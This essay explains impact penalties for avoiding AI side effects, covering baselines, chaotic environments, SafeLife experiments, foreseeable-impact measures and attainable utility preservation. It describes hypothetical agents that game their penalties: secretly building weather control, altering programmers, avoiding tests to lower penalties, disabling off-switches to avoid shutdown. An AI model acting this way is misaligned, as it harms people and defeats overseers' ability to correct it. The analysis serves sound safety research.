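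MacAskill and Mogensen offer two possible counterexamples to this view. In the first, an arms trader sells weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise have bought them from a competitor. The sale doesn't change anyone's odds of being harmed, but it still seems wrong. Unlike the shopper, though, who knows nothing about her victims, the trader knows what these particular weapons will do. In the second, a town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian if that is the only way to save more patients on board. Everyone's chance of survival improves, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think the town should not buy it. That intuition may arise because the machine's designers planned the killing. Few people object to the ambulances towns already run, which speed through traffic and occasionally hit someone.

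The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a related reply by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh. On her view, the special objection to doing harm depends on whether the action, judged in advance, raises anyone's risk of harm. A view like this still forbids running over the person on the path, whose risk rises sharply as soon as the driver sets off.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses a different solution from the philosopher David O'Brien, who suggested that the special duty may apply only to harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals. The shopper intends no deaths, so she escapes paralysis. But the driver who runs over one person to reach five others doesn't intend that death either, and most people who believe in such duties want to forbid running the person over. O'Brien's suggestion therefore gives up more of ordinary morality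 than the reply about odds.

### Is keeping still really doing nothing?

The argument also assumes that someone who keeps still merely allows what follows. On the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's account, people make something happen if only a small minority of the ways they could have behaved would have led to it. Sitting motionless is one very specific way to behave, and it leads to one very specific future. On this account, the motionless person makes that future happen, so paralysis has no advantage.

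MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole future can depend on keeping still even if no single event in it does. Suppose keeping still leads to three events, and every alternative leads to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Each event then happens under two-thirds of the alternatives, but all three happen together only if the agent keeps still. This reply works poorly for distant births, because a particular person born 300 years from now would exist under almost none of the alternatives. MacAskill and Mogensen's better answer is that many philosophers reject Bennett's account. A man who lies daydreaming while dust settles on a circuit and sets off a bomb seems to let the victim die rather than kill him. But they concede that they are not totally confident that the argument favours immobility.

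Their own preferred response is to accept a demanding duty to improve the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The possible benefits of such work are as large and as lasting as the unforeseeable harms, so it could be permissible where shopping is not. But *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, that work would be forbidden too. The response also gives no permission for an ordinary trip to the shops, so the reply about odds is more attractive. (A penalty on changing the world can drive an artificial agent to inaction as well, which is a problem for later.)

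### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, and the list is never complete. Around 1930, manufacturers began replacing the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer. Chemists did not realize until 1974 that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. A careful engineer in 1930 would have left that outcome off the list altogether, rather than including it with too low a probability.

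*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, but cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter to that goal. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness and doubts that people's intuitions make up for it. DiGiovanni therefore proposes an expected value that explicitly allows for unimagined outcomes, but argues that it does not let anyone rank one strategy above another, so impartial altruists should suspend judgment.

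Suspending judgment differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two charities will choose whichever one comes with a small extra benefit, but someone who has suspended judgment may still be unable to choose, because the extra benefit is tiny compared with what they don't know.

Not knowing whether unimagined outcomes are good or bad doesn't show that they cancel. Greaves's argument for cancelling depends on matching pairs of stories, and nobody has stories about outcomes they haven't imagined. Actions also differ in how much they are likely to leave unimagined. Releasing a new chemical into the air worldwide leaves far more room for surprises than releasing water vapour, and a person can know this without knowing what the surprises will be.

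Critics have proposed limits to the argument. *A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends trusting simple, robust arguments over complex, fragile ones and not searching for ever more exotic considerations. This is sensible advice for avoiding clever mistakes, but simple arguments can also miss serious side effects. "Chlorofluorocarbons are not poisonous, so they are safe" was a simple argument that missed their damage to the ozone layer. *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks when a person's understanding of a decision becomes too coarse to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni recognizes a version of this problem but thinks understanding becomes too coarse somewhere before the goal of promoting everyone's good. DiGiovanni's 2026 restatement, *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises to help readers identify which one they reject.

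The argument is strongest against the goal it was written to address, which requires comparing total consequences for all time. Someone who only wants to avoid flooding a particular town can ignore most of those consequences. They may still overlook a cause of flooding, but they have far fewer outcomes to imagine.

### Sorting the effects of an action

For practical purposes, unforeseeable effects fall into three groups, and a single action can have effects in all of them. The test is to take a story about how the action might do harm and replace the action with inaction.

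| Kind of effect | Result of the swap | Example from a data centre | How to treat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetrical noise | The new story is equally plausible | A change of fan speed alters which storms form next month | Leave it out of the expected value |
| Conflicting evidence | The new story is less plausible, but there are separate reasons on the other side | Cheaper cooling saves electricity but may encourage companies to build more data centres | Estimate it, and keep the range of probabilities |
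| Unimagined outcomes | There is no story to swap | A new coolant has an effect that nobody has considered | Judge the scope for surprises from how new and how widespread the action is |

Unforeseeable effects can be ignored only if the good and bad ones are equally likely and carry equal moral weight. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than preventing one is good must therefore also accept something like the reply about odds to avoid the Paralysis Argument.

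Research can make an unforeseeable effect foreseeable. Before 1974, nobody had imagined that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. That year, scientists and manufacturers began arguing about whether they did. By the late 1980s, the evidence was strong enough for governments to agree to phase the chemicals out.

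## Why impact penalties fail in chaotic environments

A person can decide to ignore effects that are as likely to be good as bad. An AI will do so only if its designers build that into its goal, and one of the best-known proposals for avoiding side effects leaves it out. The proposal is an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how far it changes the world from a baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the general form:

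reward = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

Here λ is a weight that the designer chooses. It is unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent, which has the same symbol.

An impact penalty is appealing because nobody has to list every possible harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes one robot that could save time by walking through a vase and another that must break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that a penalty could make even a carelessly chosen goal safe, so that a very powerful AI told to make paperclips would make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone.

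### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues used a simulated restaurant to show why the starting state makes a poor baseline. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. When the starting state was the baseline, two of the three distance measures they tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

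The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a difference, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes a worse case, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been.

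The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, taking everything the agent did earlier as given. Once the vase is off the belt, the next baseline contains an intact vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put it back.

If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at first, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline includes the fall too, so the penalty misses it. To catch such delayed effects, the agent simulates two futures, one after acting and one after not acting, and compares them over time, assuming it does nothing further in either. In a chaotic world the two futures keep diverging, even if the action only slightly changed a fan's speed.

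*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes comparison with an inactive agent as common in research on side effects, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses the stepwise version of this baseline because it penalizes each action only once. Neither version is safe if inaction is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. Similarly, a data centre could overheat if its cooling AI stopped sending commands, so the examples below assume that a backup system takes over.

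### No weight that selects normal cooling

Suppose the cooling AI has three options. It can do nothing, which is worth 0 because the backup system does the work. It can cool the data centre normally, which is worth 9. Or it can bring on an ice age, which is worth 10 because it makes cooling slightly cheaper. The last two options both eventually move almost every air molecule to a different place, so if the distance measures how much air has moved, it is the same for both, say 1.

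| Option | Task value | Distance | Reward if λ = 5 | Reward if λ = 9.5 | Reward if λ = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 9 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Bring on an ice age | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −5 |

The AI brings on the ice age if λ is below 10 and does nothing if λ is above 10. No value of λ makes it cool the building normally, because the ice age carries the same penalty as normal cooling and is worth 1 more.

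The two distances do not have to be exactly equal for this to happen. Let c be the distance for normal cooling and i the distance for the ice age. The AI prefers normal cooling to the ice age if

9 − λc > 10 − λi, which means λ > 1/(i − c)

and it prefers normal cooling to doing nothing if λ < 9/c. Some λ satisfies both conditions only if c is less than 0.9 × i. In a world without chaos, normal cooling might have a distance of 0.01 and the ice age a distance of 1, and any λ from about 1.01 to 900 would work. Chaos removes this wide safe range by making normal cooling look almost as drastic as the ice age.

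The same problem arises in the rainy town, where adjusting the fans changed the weather on 42 days out of 100 and making the region wetter changed it on 46. Suppose the penalty is λ times the number of changed days, and the two actions are worth 9 and 10 to the AI. Adjusting the fans is worth 90 percent as much as making the region wetter but incurs more than 90 percent of the penalty, so no λ makes the AI choose the fans. It makes the region wetter if λ is below about 0.22 and does nothing if λ is higher.

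A more extreme action would be easier to rule out. One that raised the daily chance of rain from 30 to 50 percent would change 50 days, and the AI would choose the fans for any λ between 0.125 and about 0.21. A penalty of this kind can therefore prevent a large change in the climate while allowing a smaller one.

### Hurricanes that move but do not multiply

An impact penalty could measure something broader than the positions of air molecules, such as average temperature. This would easily distinguish an ice age from normal cooling, but broad quantities can miss other kinds of harm.

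Suppose the AI's third option is to steer hurricanes into industrial countries. The hurricanes destroy factories that emit greenhouse gases, so the planet stays cooler and the servers are cheaper to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays the same. Cooling the servers normally also changes which hurricanes form and where they go, but it doesn't make them more likely to hit cities.

If the distance is the change in the number of hurricanes, it is zero for all three options, and the AI steers the hurricanes for any value of λ. If the distance counts every hurricane that follows a different path, normal cooling and steering both score close to the maximum, and the AI faces the same choice as in the ice-age case. To distinguish steering from normal cooling, the distance has to depend on where hurricanes strike or how much damage they do.

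The difficulty also arises in environments that aren't chaotic. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless, such as oxygen. The designers can fix this by telling the AI which kinds of waste matter, but they wanted a penalty so that they wouldn't have to specify such things.

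### Inaction

According to Lindner and colleagues, an agent whose ordinary actions set off large changes will either do nothing or have a penalty too weak to prevent side effects. This is a problem only if the agent needs those actions for its work. If firing a weapon had chaotic effects and moving around did not, a heavy penalty on chaotic effects would be desirable. But a cooling AI can't do its job without causing chaotic effects, because the job requires moving air.

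Designers often look for a good λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the designers of the cooling AI start at 20 and lower λ by 1 at a time. The AI does nothing while λ is above 10. At 10 it is indifferent between doing nothing and causing an ice age. At 9 it causes the ice age, which may be the first thing anyone sees it do.

In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer could lower the weight on an AI's impact penalty a million times without any result, then skip the safe range completely with the next step. Smaller steps help only if a safe range exists, and Armstrong and Levinstein thought there might not be one. Even the news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems, so any useful action might have a large impact through human reactions alone.

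Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when λ has become too low. The agent may know about long-term harm that its designers cannot foresee, so an action may look safe to them and still cause harm.

### Permissiveness

A penalty that has reached its maximum cannot discourage further interference. In Arbital's account, the agent reasons that if influencing a single butterfly will rearrange all the atoms in the atmosphere anyway, "you might as well have them end ...". A cooling AI with a λ of 5 incurs the full penalty of 5 as soon as it adjusts a fan, so causing a hurricane or directing a lightning strike at a target does not increase the penalty.

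Such a penalty therefore would not restrain an agent that used chaos deliberately. An AI that learned to steer the weather with small nudges could cause great harm on purpose and receive no larger penalty than it would for running its cooling fans.

Some definitions of impact make the penalty useless against every action, including doing nothing. Suppose the distance is the number of things in the world that the agent influences at all. Merely deciding to do nothing moves electrons in the agent's processor, and their tiny gravitational pull eventually reaches everything within range of light. Every option then has the same distance D, and the agent compares

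task value of A − λD with task value of B − λD

The λD terms cancel, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

### Stasis

An agent that plans ahead can reduce its future penalties by making the world less sensitive to its actions. Arbital gives the example of an AI that secretly sets up a weather-control system during its first task. Building the system disturbs the weather, but the agent's later actions no longer affect it.

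Suppose the cooling AI works for 100 days with a stepwise baseline, and causing an ice age is not among its options. Normal cooling is worth 9 a day and, without weather control, produces a distance of 1 each day. If λ is 12, each day of cooling scores 9 − 12 = −3, so the AI does nothing and ends with 0. If it can instead spend the first day building a weather-control system that runs by itself, the penalty for that day is 12, because the distance cannot exceed 1. On each of the other 99 days, the system holds the weather on the same course whether or not the AI adjusts its fans, so cooling carries no penalty. The total is 99 × 9 − 12 = 879.

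Raising λ, the usual response to an agent that has too much impact, strengthens the incentive to control the weather. If λ is 1, the AI scores 800 without weather control and 890 with it, a gain of 90. If λ is 12, the gain is 879. The result doesn't depend on the distance having a maximum of 1. The AI would still score higher with weather control even if building the system counted as 70 times as large a change as a day of cooling.

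Stasis is harder to achieve with the ordinary inaction baseline than with the stepwise baseline, for which almost any steady course is enough. With the inaction baseline, the AI would have to make the weather follow the course it would have taken if the AI had never acted. Nobody can observe that course, and the AI could forecast it for only a few weeks.

The agent might also try to keep people close to the baseline. Arbital suggests that an AI might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. A powerful enough AI might even spread across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to the baseline. In both cases, the AI behaves like the agent that took the sushi off the belt, but on a far larger scale.

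### Why better prediction makes matters worse

Lindner and colleagues conclude that an impact penalty gives a more capable agent a stronger incentive to do nothing, because an agent with a powerful model of physics traces the consequences of each action in more detail.

Although both courses of events lie beyond the agent's forecast horizon, it can calculate the expected distance between them from how much two randomly chosen days in the same season usually differ. It does not need to know which storms it will cause or prevent.

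Suppose the cooling AI starts with a simple model in which the fans affect only the building and the air around it. Normal cooling has a distance of 0.01 and an ice age has a distance of 1. When the AI later gets a better model that includes the fans' effect on distant weather, the distance for normal cooling rises to 1. The table gives the rewards for two values of λ.

| Option | λ = 5, simple model | λ = 5, better model | λ = 100, simple model | λ = 100, better model |
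| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 8.95 | 4 | 8 | −91 |
| Bring on an ice age | 5 | 5 | −90 | −90 |

With the simple model, the AI cools normally whether λ is 5 or 100, and its designers may conclude that the penalty works. With the better model, it causes an ice age if λ is 5 and does nothing if λ is 100, even though its goal and the real effect of its fans are the same.

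Arbital warns that this could happen after an AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down. A penalty that fails by causing inaction is much less dangerous, since people would notice that the AI had stopped working and could investigate.

Existing weather models already differ in this way. Pangu-Weather misses the distant effects of a fan. If engineers replaced it with a physics-based model that has realistic error growth, the AI's estimate of its own impact would rise enormously. An upgrade that improved the AI's understanding of the atmosphere could therefore disable its safety penalty.

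Looking further ahead can also make human concerns seem negligible. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that predicts that the slight shift its actions caused in the Earth's balance will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the penalty depends on how much mass ends up in a different place, killing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to it.

Keeping the agent ignorant is not a good solution because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid harmful ones. Designers could let it predict in detail but measure its impact with a coarser description of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose. However, chaos can affect coarse descriptions too, since they may include the weather in a particular city. An advanced AI might also change how it represents the world, and its designers would then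 lose control over the level of detail.

The agent may even have a reason to make its model worse. Naiff and Goel note that because the penalty depends on the agent's own estimate of its impact, the agent could lower the penalty by coming to believe that its actions change very little. They consider this incentive stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false belief about impact would also free the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. In their review, they found little research on the problem.

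### What happened in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests a simple impact penalty in a game with complicated dynamics. The game takes place on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent moves around the grid and earns points by creating some patterns or removing others.

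The grid also contains green patterns, which are fragile and have no effect on the score. A careful agent should leave them alone without being told to. Some levels have spawners, which create yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns spread and soon grow back when disturbed.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents by trial and error, with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from goal cells and the agent's own position. They chose the starting state as the baseline partly because it does not require the agent to simulate the game, and they did not expect it to work well in a changing environment. They measured side effects more carefully afterwards, by continuing each game for 1,000 steps both with and without the agent's earlier actions and comparing the average density of each type of cell across the grid.

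The following results come from levels where the agent had to remove patterns while spawners were active. All scores run from about 0 to 1. Random variation produces a yellow side-effect score of about 0.1 even if the agent never touches a yellow cell.

| Penalty λ | Share of task completed | Side effects on green patterns | Side effects on yellow patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
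| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a λ of 0.5, the agents did slightly less damage to the green patterns but destroyed the newly generated yellow ones, because this brought the grid closer to its starting state. In an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything, which is a small-scale version of stasis. With a λ of 1.5, the agents completed almost none of the task, and the side effects disappeared because the agents did so little.

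The penalty did better in levels without spawners. In the corresponding removal task, a λ of 1 reduced green side effects from 0.27 to 0.19, and the share of the task completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. It did worst in a navigation task, where the agent only had to reach an exit. A λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 percent to 6.7 percent without improving safety. The agents had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so their design probably explains part of the poor performance.

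These results are stronger evidence against the starting-state baseline than against impact penalties in general. An inaction baseline would have removed the agent's reason to destroy the yellow patterns, because the spawners would have created patterns even if the agent had done nothing. The ice-age case, which SafeLife did not test, would still be difficult with an inaction baseline.

### Later tests

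In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) repeated the comparison on four SafeLife tasks, using a similar penalty on changed cells. In the three tasks without spawners, this penalty kept side effects low, though the agents earned less reward than under some other methods. In the task with spawners, the agents wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

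Turner and colleagues had more success with a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve an arbitrarily chosen goal. In the task with spawners, agents trained with this penalty earned 111 percent of the reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects of agents trained without one. So an impact penalty can work in an environment with random changes, depending on what it measures. It still needed a suitable weight, λ, because in one of the tasks without spawners the agents stopped moving when λ was too high.

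In these main comparisons, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. In a separate experiment on one task, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although the penalized agents still caused fewer than the unpenalized ones. Side effects are also easier to avoid in SafeLife than in the atmosphere, where an agent that moves air cannot avoid affecting the weather. In SafeLife, each cell affects only its neighbours and many patterns soon settle down, so an agent can often protect a green pattern by keeping away from it.

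More recent work on AI agents that use software tools avoids the problem by checking what the agent had permission to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark that separates whether the agent completed the task from whether it changed anything without authorization. Counting changes is sensible for office software, where a file normally stays the same unless a person or program edits it.

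## Counting only foreseeable impact

The impact penalties that fail in chaotic environments compare one exact course of events with another. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead, so that an effect counts only if a forecaster could have predicted, before the AI acted, that the action would make it more or less likely. If changing a fan's speed alters which storms form next month but leaves the chance of a storm the same everywhere, the change has no foreseeable impact.

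### How the measure works

In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI turns on only if a signal reaches it along a wire. The signal passes through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI might therefore really stay off, and that possibility is the baseline. The penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

- X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on. "Not X" is the event that the AI stays off.
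- V is a description of the world by a list of broad quantities, each rounded to a limited number of values.
- P(V | X) is the probability that the world will fit description V if the AI turns on, and P(V | not X) is the probability if it stays off.
- The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and "max" picks the description for which the difference is largest.

The AI's total score is its task value minus λR, where λ is the penalty weight as before.

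The measure needs coarse-grained descriptions of the world, because an exact arrangement of atoms that includes a running AI has zero probability if the AI is off, so exact descriptions would never match. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest quantities as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or even billions of them, so that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some. The AI only estimates how its own activity changes the probabilities of their values, so nobody has to measure them. Designers leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity use.

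### Steered hurricanes

Suppose V records only whether a hurricane hits a certain city this year. The cooling AI has the same options as before, including steering hurricanes to destroy factories.

| Option | Task value | Chance of a hurricane in the city | R | Score if λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 9 | 2% | 0 | 9 |
| Steer hurricanes | 10 | 60% | 0.58 | 7.1 |

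The AI cools normally for any λ above 1/0.58, or about 1.7. There is no upper limit, because normal cooling carries no penalty. Even if normal cooling shifted the odds by 0.001, λ could be as high as 9,000. The AI also loses its reason to build a weather-control system, since it is no longer penalized for disturbing the weather each day.

The zero for normal cooling depends on Park's argument that small disturbances don't change the probabilities. Lindner and colleagues also favour comparing probabilities, because countless disturbances unrelated to the AI also change the weather, and probabilities average over them. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned the idea into a working penalty.

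Sampling error is one practical difficulty. An AI could estimate the odds by running a weather model 1,000 times with its action and 1,000 times without, adding small random disturbances each time. For an outcome with a 50% chance, the two sets of runs would typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance. Across a billion such independent outcomes, the largest chance difference would be about 14 points. Normal cooling would therefore appear to have an R of 0.14, which is well below 0.58 but large enough to hide smaller real effects.

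Each nudge from an AI that steers by feedback may barely change the odds, but a penalty that adds up these changes will still capture their total. For example, the chance that the hurricane will hit the city if the AI stops intervening now starts at 2 percent and ends at either 100 or 0. Luck moves this chance up and down along the way, but these movements average out to zero. If the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, its nudges must therefore add 58 points on average. A penalty that leaves out changes below 1 point could miss all of them, because the AI could add 58 points through 100 nudges of 0.58 points each.

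### Two problems with taking the maximum

The formula works in the hurricane example because V contains a single quantity. Suppose the designers add 20 unrelated yes-or-no quantities to V, each with a 50% chance of being yes. There are then about a million descriptions in which the hurricane hits the city, and steering changes the probability of each by 0.58 divided by a million. With the billions of quantities that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, R would be practically zero whether or not the AI steered hurricanes.

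Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Taking the maximum over groups of descriptions, such as all those in which the hurricane hits, solves this problem, because R is then 0.58 again however many unrelated quantities V contains.

The second problem is that R cannot exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no upper limit. Suppose the AI raises the hurricane risk from 2 to 60 percent in several cities independently. With the groups included, R is 0.58 for one city, 0.80 for two and 0.88 for three. Each further city adds less to the penalty, so a milder form of the permissiveness problem returns. Adding up the shifts city by city would avoid this, because each city would add 0.58, but the designers would then have to decide which shifts to include.

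### The voter's breakfast

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate their idea with an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

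If the AI has no idea which breakfast favours Alice, her chance of winning is the same either way and R is zero. If the AI knows the voter well enough to predict the effect, R could be close to 1 for the same breakfast.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan is unsure whether a close call should count as low impact, because an agent that could settle many close calls might have too much influence over important features of the world. Suppose an AI raises the chances of Alice's party from 50 to 52 percent in each of 1,000 independent local elections. The party's chance of winning more than half of them rises from about 50 to 90 percent. The AI's foreseeable impact is large if V includes the party's total number of wins, but small if V is checked only one election at a time.

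### A poison with no known victims

Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable impact seems to confuse what the AI knows with what it does. It asks whether this rule would let an AI release poisons into the environment as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt.

Suppose a pollutant raises each of a million people's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, which adds ten expected deaths. About 10,000 of these people would die this year anyway.

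| What the penalty counts | AI off | AI releases the pollutant | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a particular person dies | 1% | 1.001% | 0.00001 |
| Whether more than 10,000 people die | About 50% | About 54% | About 0.04 |
| Whether the pollutant kills anyone | 0% | 99.995% | Almost 1 |
| Expected number of deaths | 10,000 | 10,010 | 10 |

A penalty that counts foreseeable effects on each person separately would let the AI release the poison, because no one can predict which people will die. But a forecaster can predict the total number of deaths, just as with the ten extra days of rain in the earlier example. A penalty based on whether the poison kills anyone would apply to the release, but it would be the same for ten deaths as for ten thousand. A penalty based on the expected number of deaths would be larger for ten thousand, but only because a designer decided that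 deaths matter.

An impact penalty was supposed to spare designers such decisions. In the 2019 online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Filan suspects that a penalty will work in the real world only if it describes the world much as people do when they judge what is valuable. Teaching an AI that description might take as much human input as teaching it human values, in which case designers could teach it the values and drop the penalty. Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop an earlier penalty, replies in effect that a penalty can depend on human values and still be useful, as long as it is easier to design than a complete account of them. The poison case supports her, because a designer can make the penalty count deaths without settling how to weigh every other good and harm.

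Even a well-chosen list may miss harm that several AIs cause together. If 1,000 AIs each release a thousandth of the pollutant, each adds only 0.01 expected deaths. Arbital describes a harder case, in which a second AI will do the whole job if the first stays off. Each AI then calculates that turning it on makes almost no difference, whatever the two do. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch.

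### When it pays not to know

The penalty R depends on the AI's own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI that has trouble predicting an outcome tends to give that outcome similar odds whether the AI is on or off, which lowers the penalty. They consider this helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. But it also lowers the penalty for harm the AI could have discovered by looking.

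Whether the AI gains by avoiding tests depends on what it is unsure about. Suppose a new coolant is equally likely to add 40 percentage points to the risk that fish in a nearby river will die or to add nothing. Before any test, the expected increase is 20 points, so R is 0.2. After a test, R will be either 0.4 or 0, which is still 0.2 on average. The AI has no reason to avoid the test, and some reason to run it, since it could switch coolants if the test showed that this one adds to the risk.

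Now suppose that diverting some water will either raise a town's flood risk by 30 percentage points or lower it by 30, again with equal chances. Before any study, the two possibilities cancel, so R is 0. After a study, R is 0.3 whatever the result. With a λ of 5, learning the answer lowers the AI's score by 1.5 points, so the AI scores higher if it diverts the water without checking. Penalizing only harmful shifts would halve the average penalty for learning the answer but not remove it.

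This incentive differs from the incentive to hold false beliefs that Naiff and Goel describe, because the AI's beliefs here are reasonable given its evidence. It also affects other definitions. For example, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the AI's internal model of the world to define the expected harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision.

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains one possible remedy, though they present it as another way to define low impact. The AI estimates what an ideal forecaster would conclude:

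R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | not X, b)| )

Here P stands for the ideal forecaster's probabilities, g is a later event, b is background information from before the AI turned on, and E′ is the AI's own expectation. Suppose careful calculation from b would settle the question about the flood. The AI knows that the ideal forecaster would find a shift of 30 points up or down, so R is already 0.3 before the AI studies the question, and its ignorance no longer lowers the penalty.

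However, even an ideal forecaster would need new measurements to answer some questions. If designers imagine a forecaster with unlimited data, it could trace a fan's effect on every later storm, and normal cooling would again count as drastic under the penalty. A sensible compromise is to imagine a forecaster with whatever data a real investigation could collect.

Another remedy is to have a separate system forecast side effects, so that the AI cannot reduce its penalty by not looking for them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) takes a related approach for language-model agents, using separate evaluators to score proposed actions against a cautious default.

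A separate forecaster has to predict at least as well as the AI's own planner. Krakovna warns that an agent that isn't penalized for butterfly effects might cause them deliberately. Comparing odds prevents this only if the forecaster can predict the effects the agent is planning. If the agent plans with a realistic physics-based model and the forecaster uses Pangu-Weather, in which tiny disturbances hardly grow, weeks of carefully steering the weather could look harmless.

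Designers could also require the AI to investigate before it acts, and to investigate more when the action is new or widespread. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a cue to ask the designer for feedback, and Arbital suggests giving operators a list of a plan's largest effects. Both ideas help only with effects the AI has already noticed. A required investigation could find others, but someone would have to check that the AI had actually carried it out.

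### Measuring what the agent could still achieve

The penalty that did better in SafeLife, on changes in what the agent could achieve, is a form of attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals alongside its real task and define

reward = task reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅))

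The letter s stands for the current situation, a for the action, and ∅ for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Σ sums over all the extra goals. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the goals.

Suppose the cooling AI has three extra goals: keeping a port open, making machine parts and growing wheat. If it does nothing now, it could achieve scores of 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24. Adjusting the fans changes which storms form but not the scores the AI could expect, so the penalty is zero. Steering hurricanes into factories lowers the scores to 7, 2 and 5. The changes add up to 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 10/24, or about 0.42. Like R, this measure doesn't count weather changes that cancel out on average.

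The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Avoiding shutdown would increase its ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a similar penalty but counts only negative changes, so it lacks this protection.

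Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a different possible side effect, such as disabling an off-switch or pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The agent avoided all five side effects, even though its extra goals were random. In one set of tests, five random goals were enough. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch. A version that learned by trial and error also disabled it, because it compared only the next step and shutdown came a step later. The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead.

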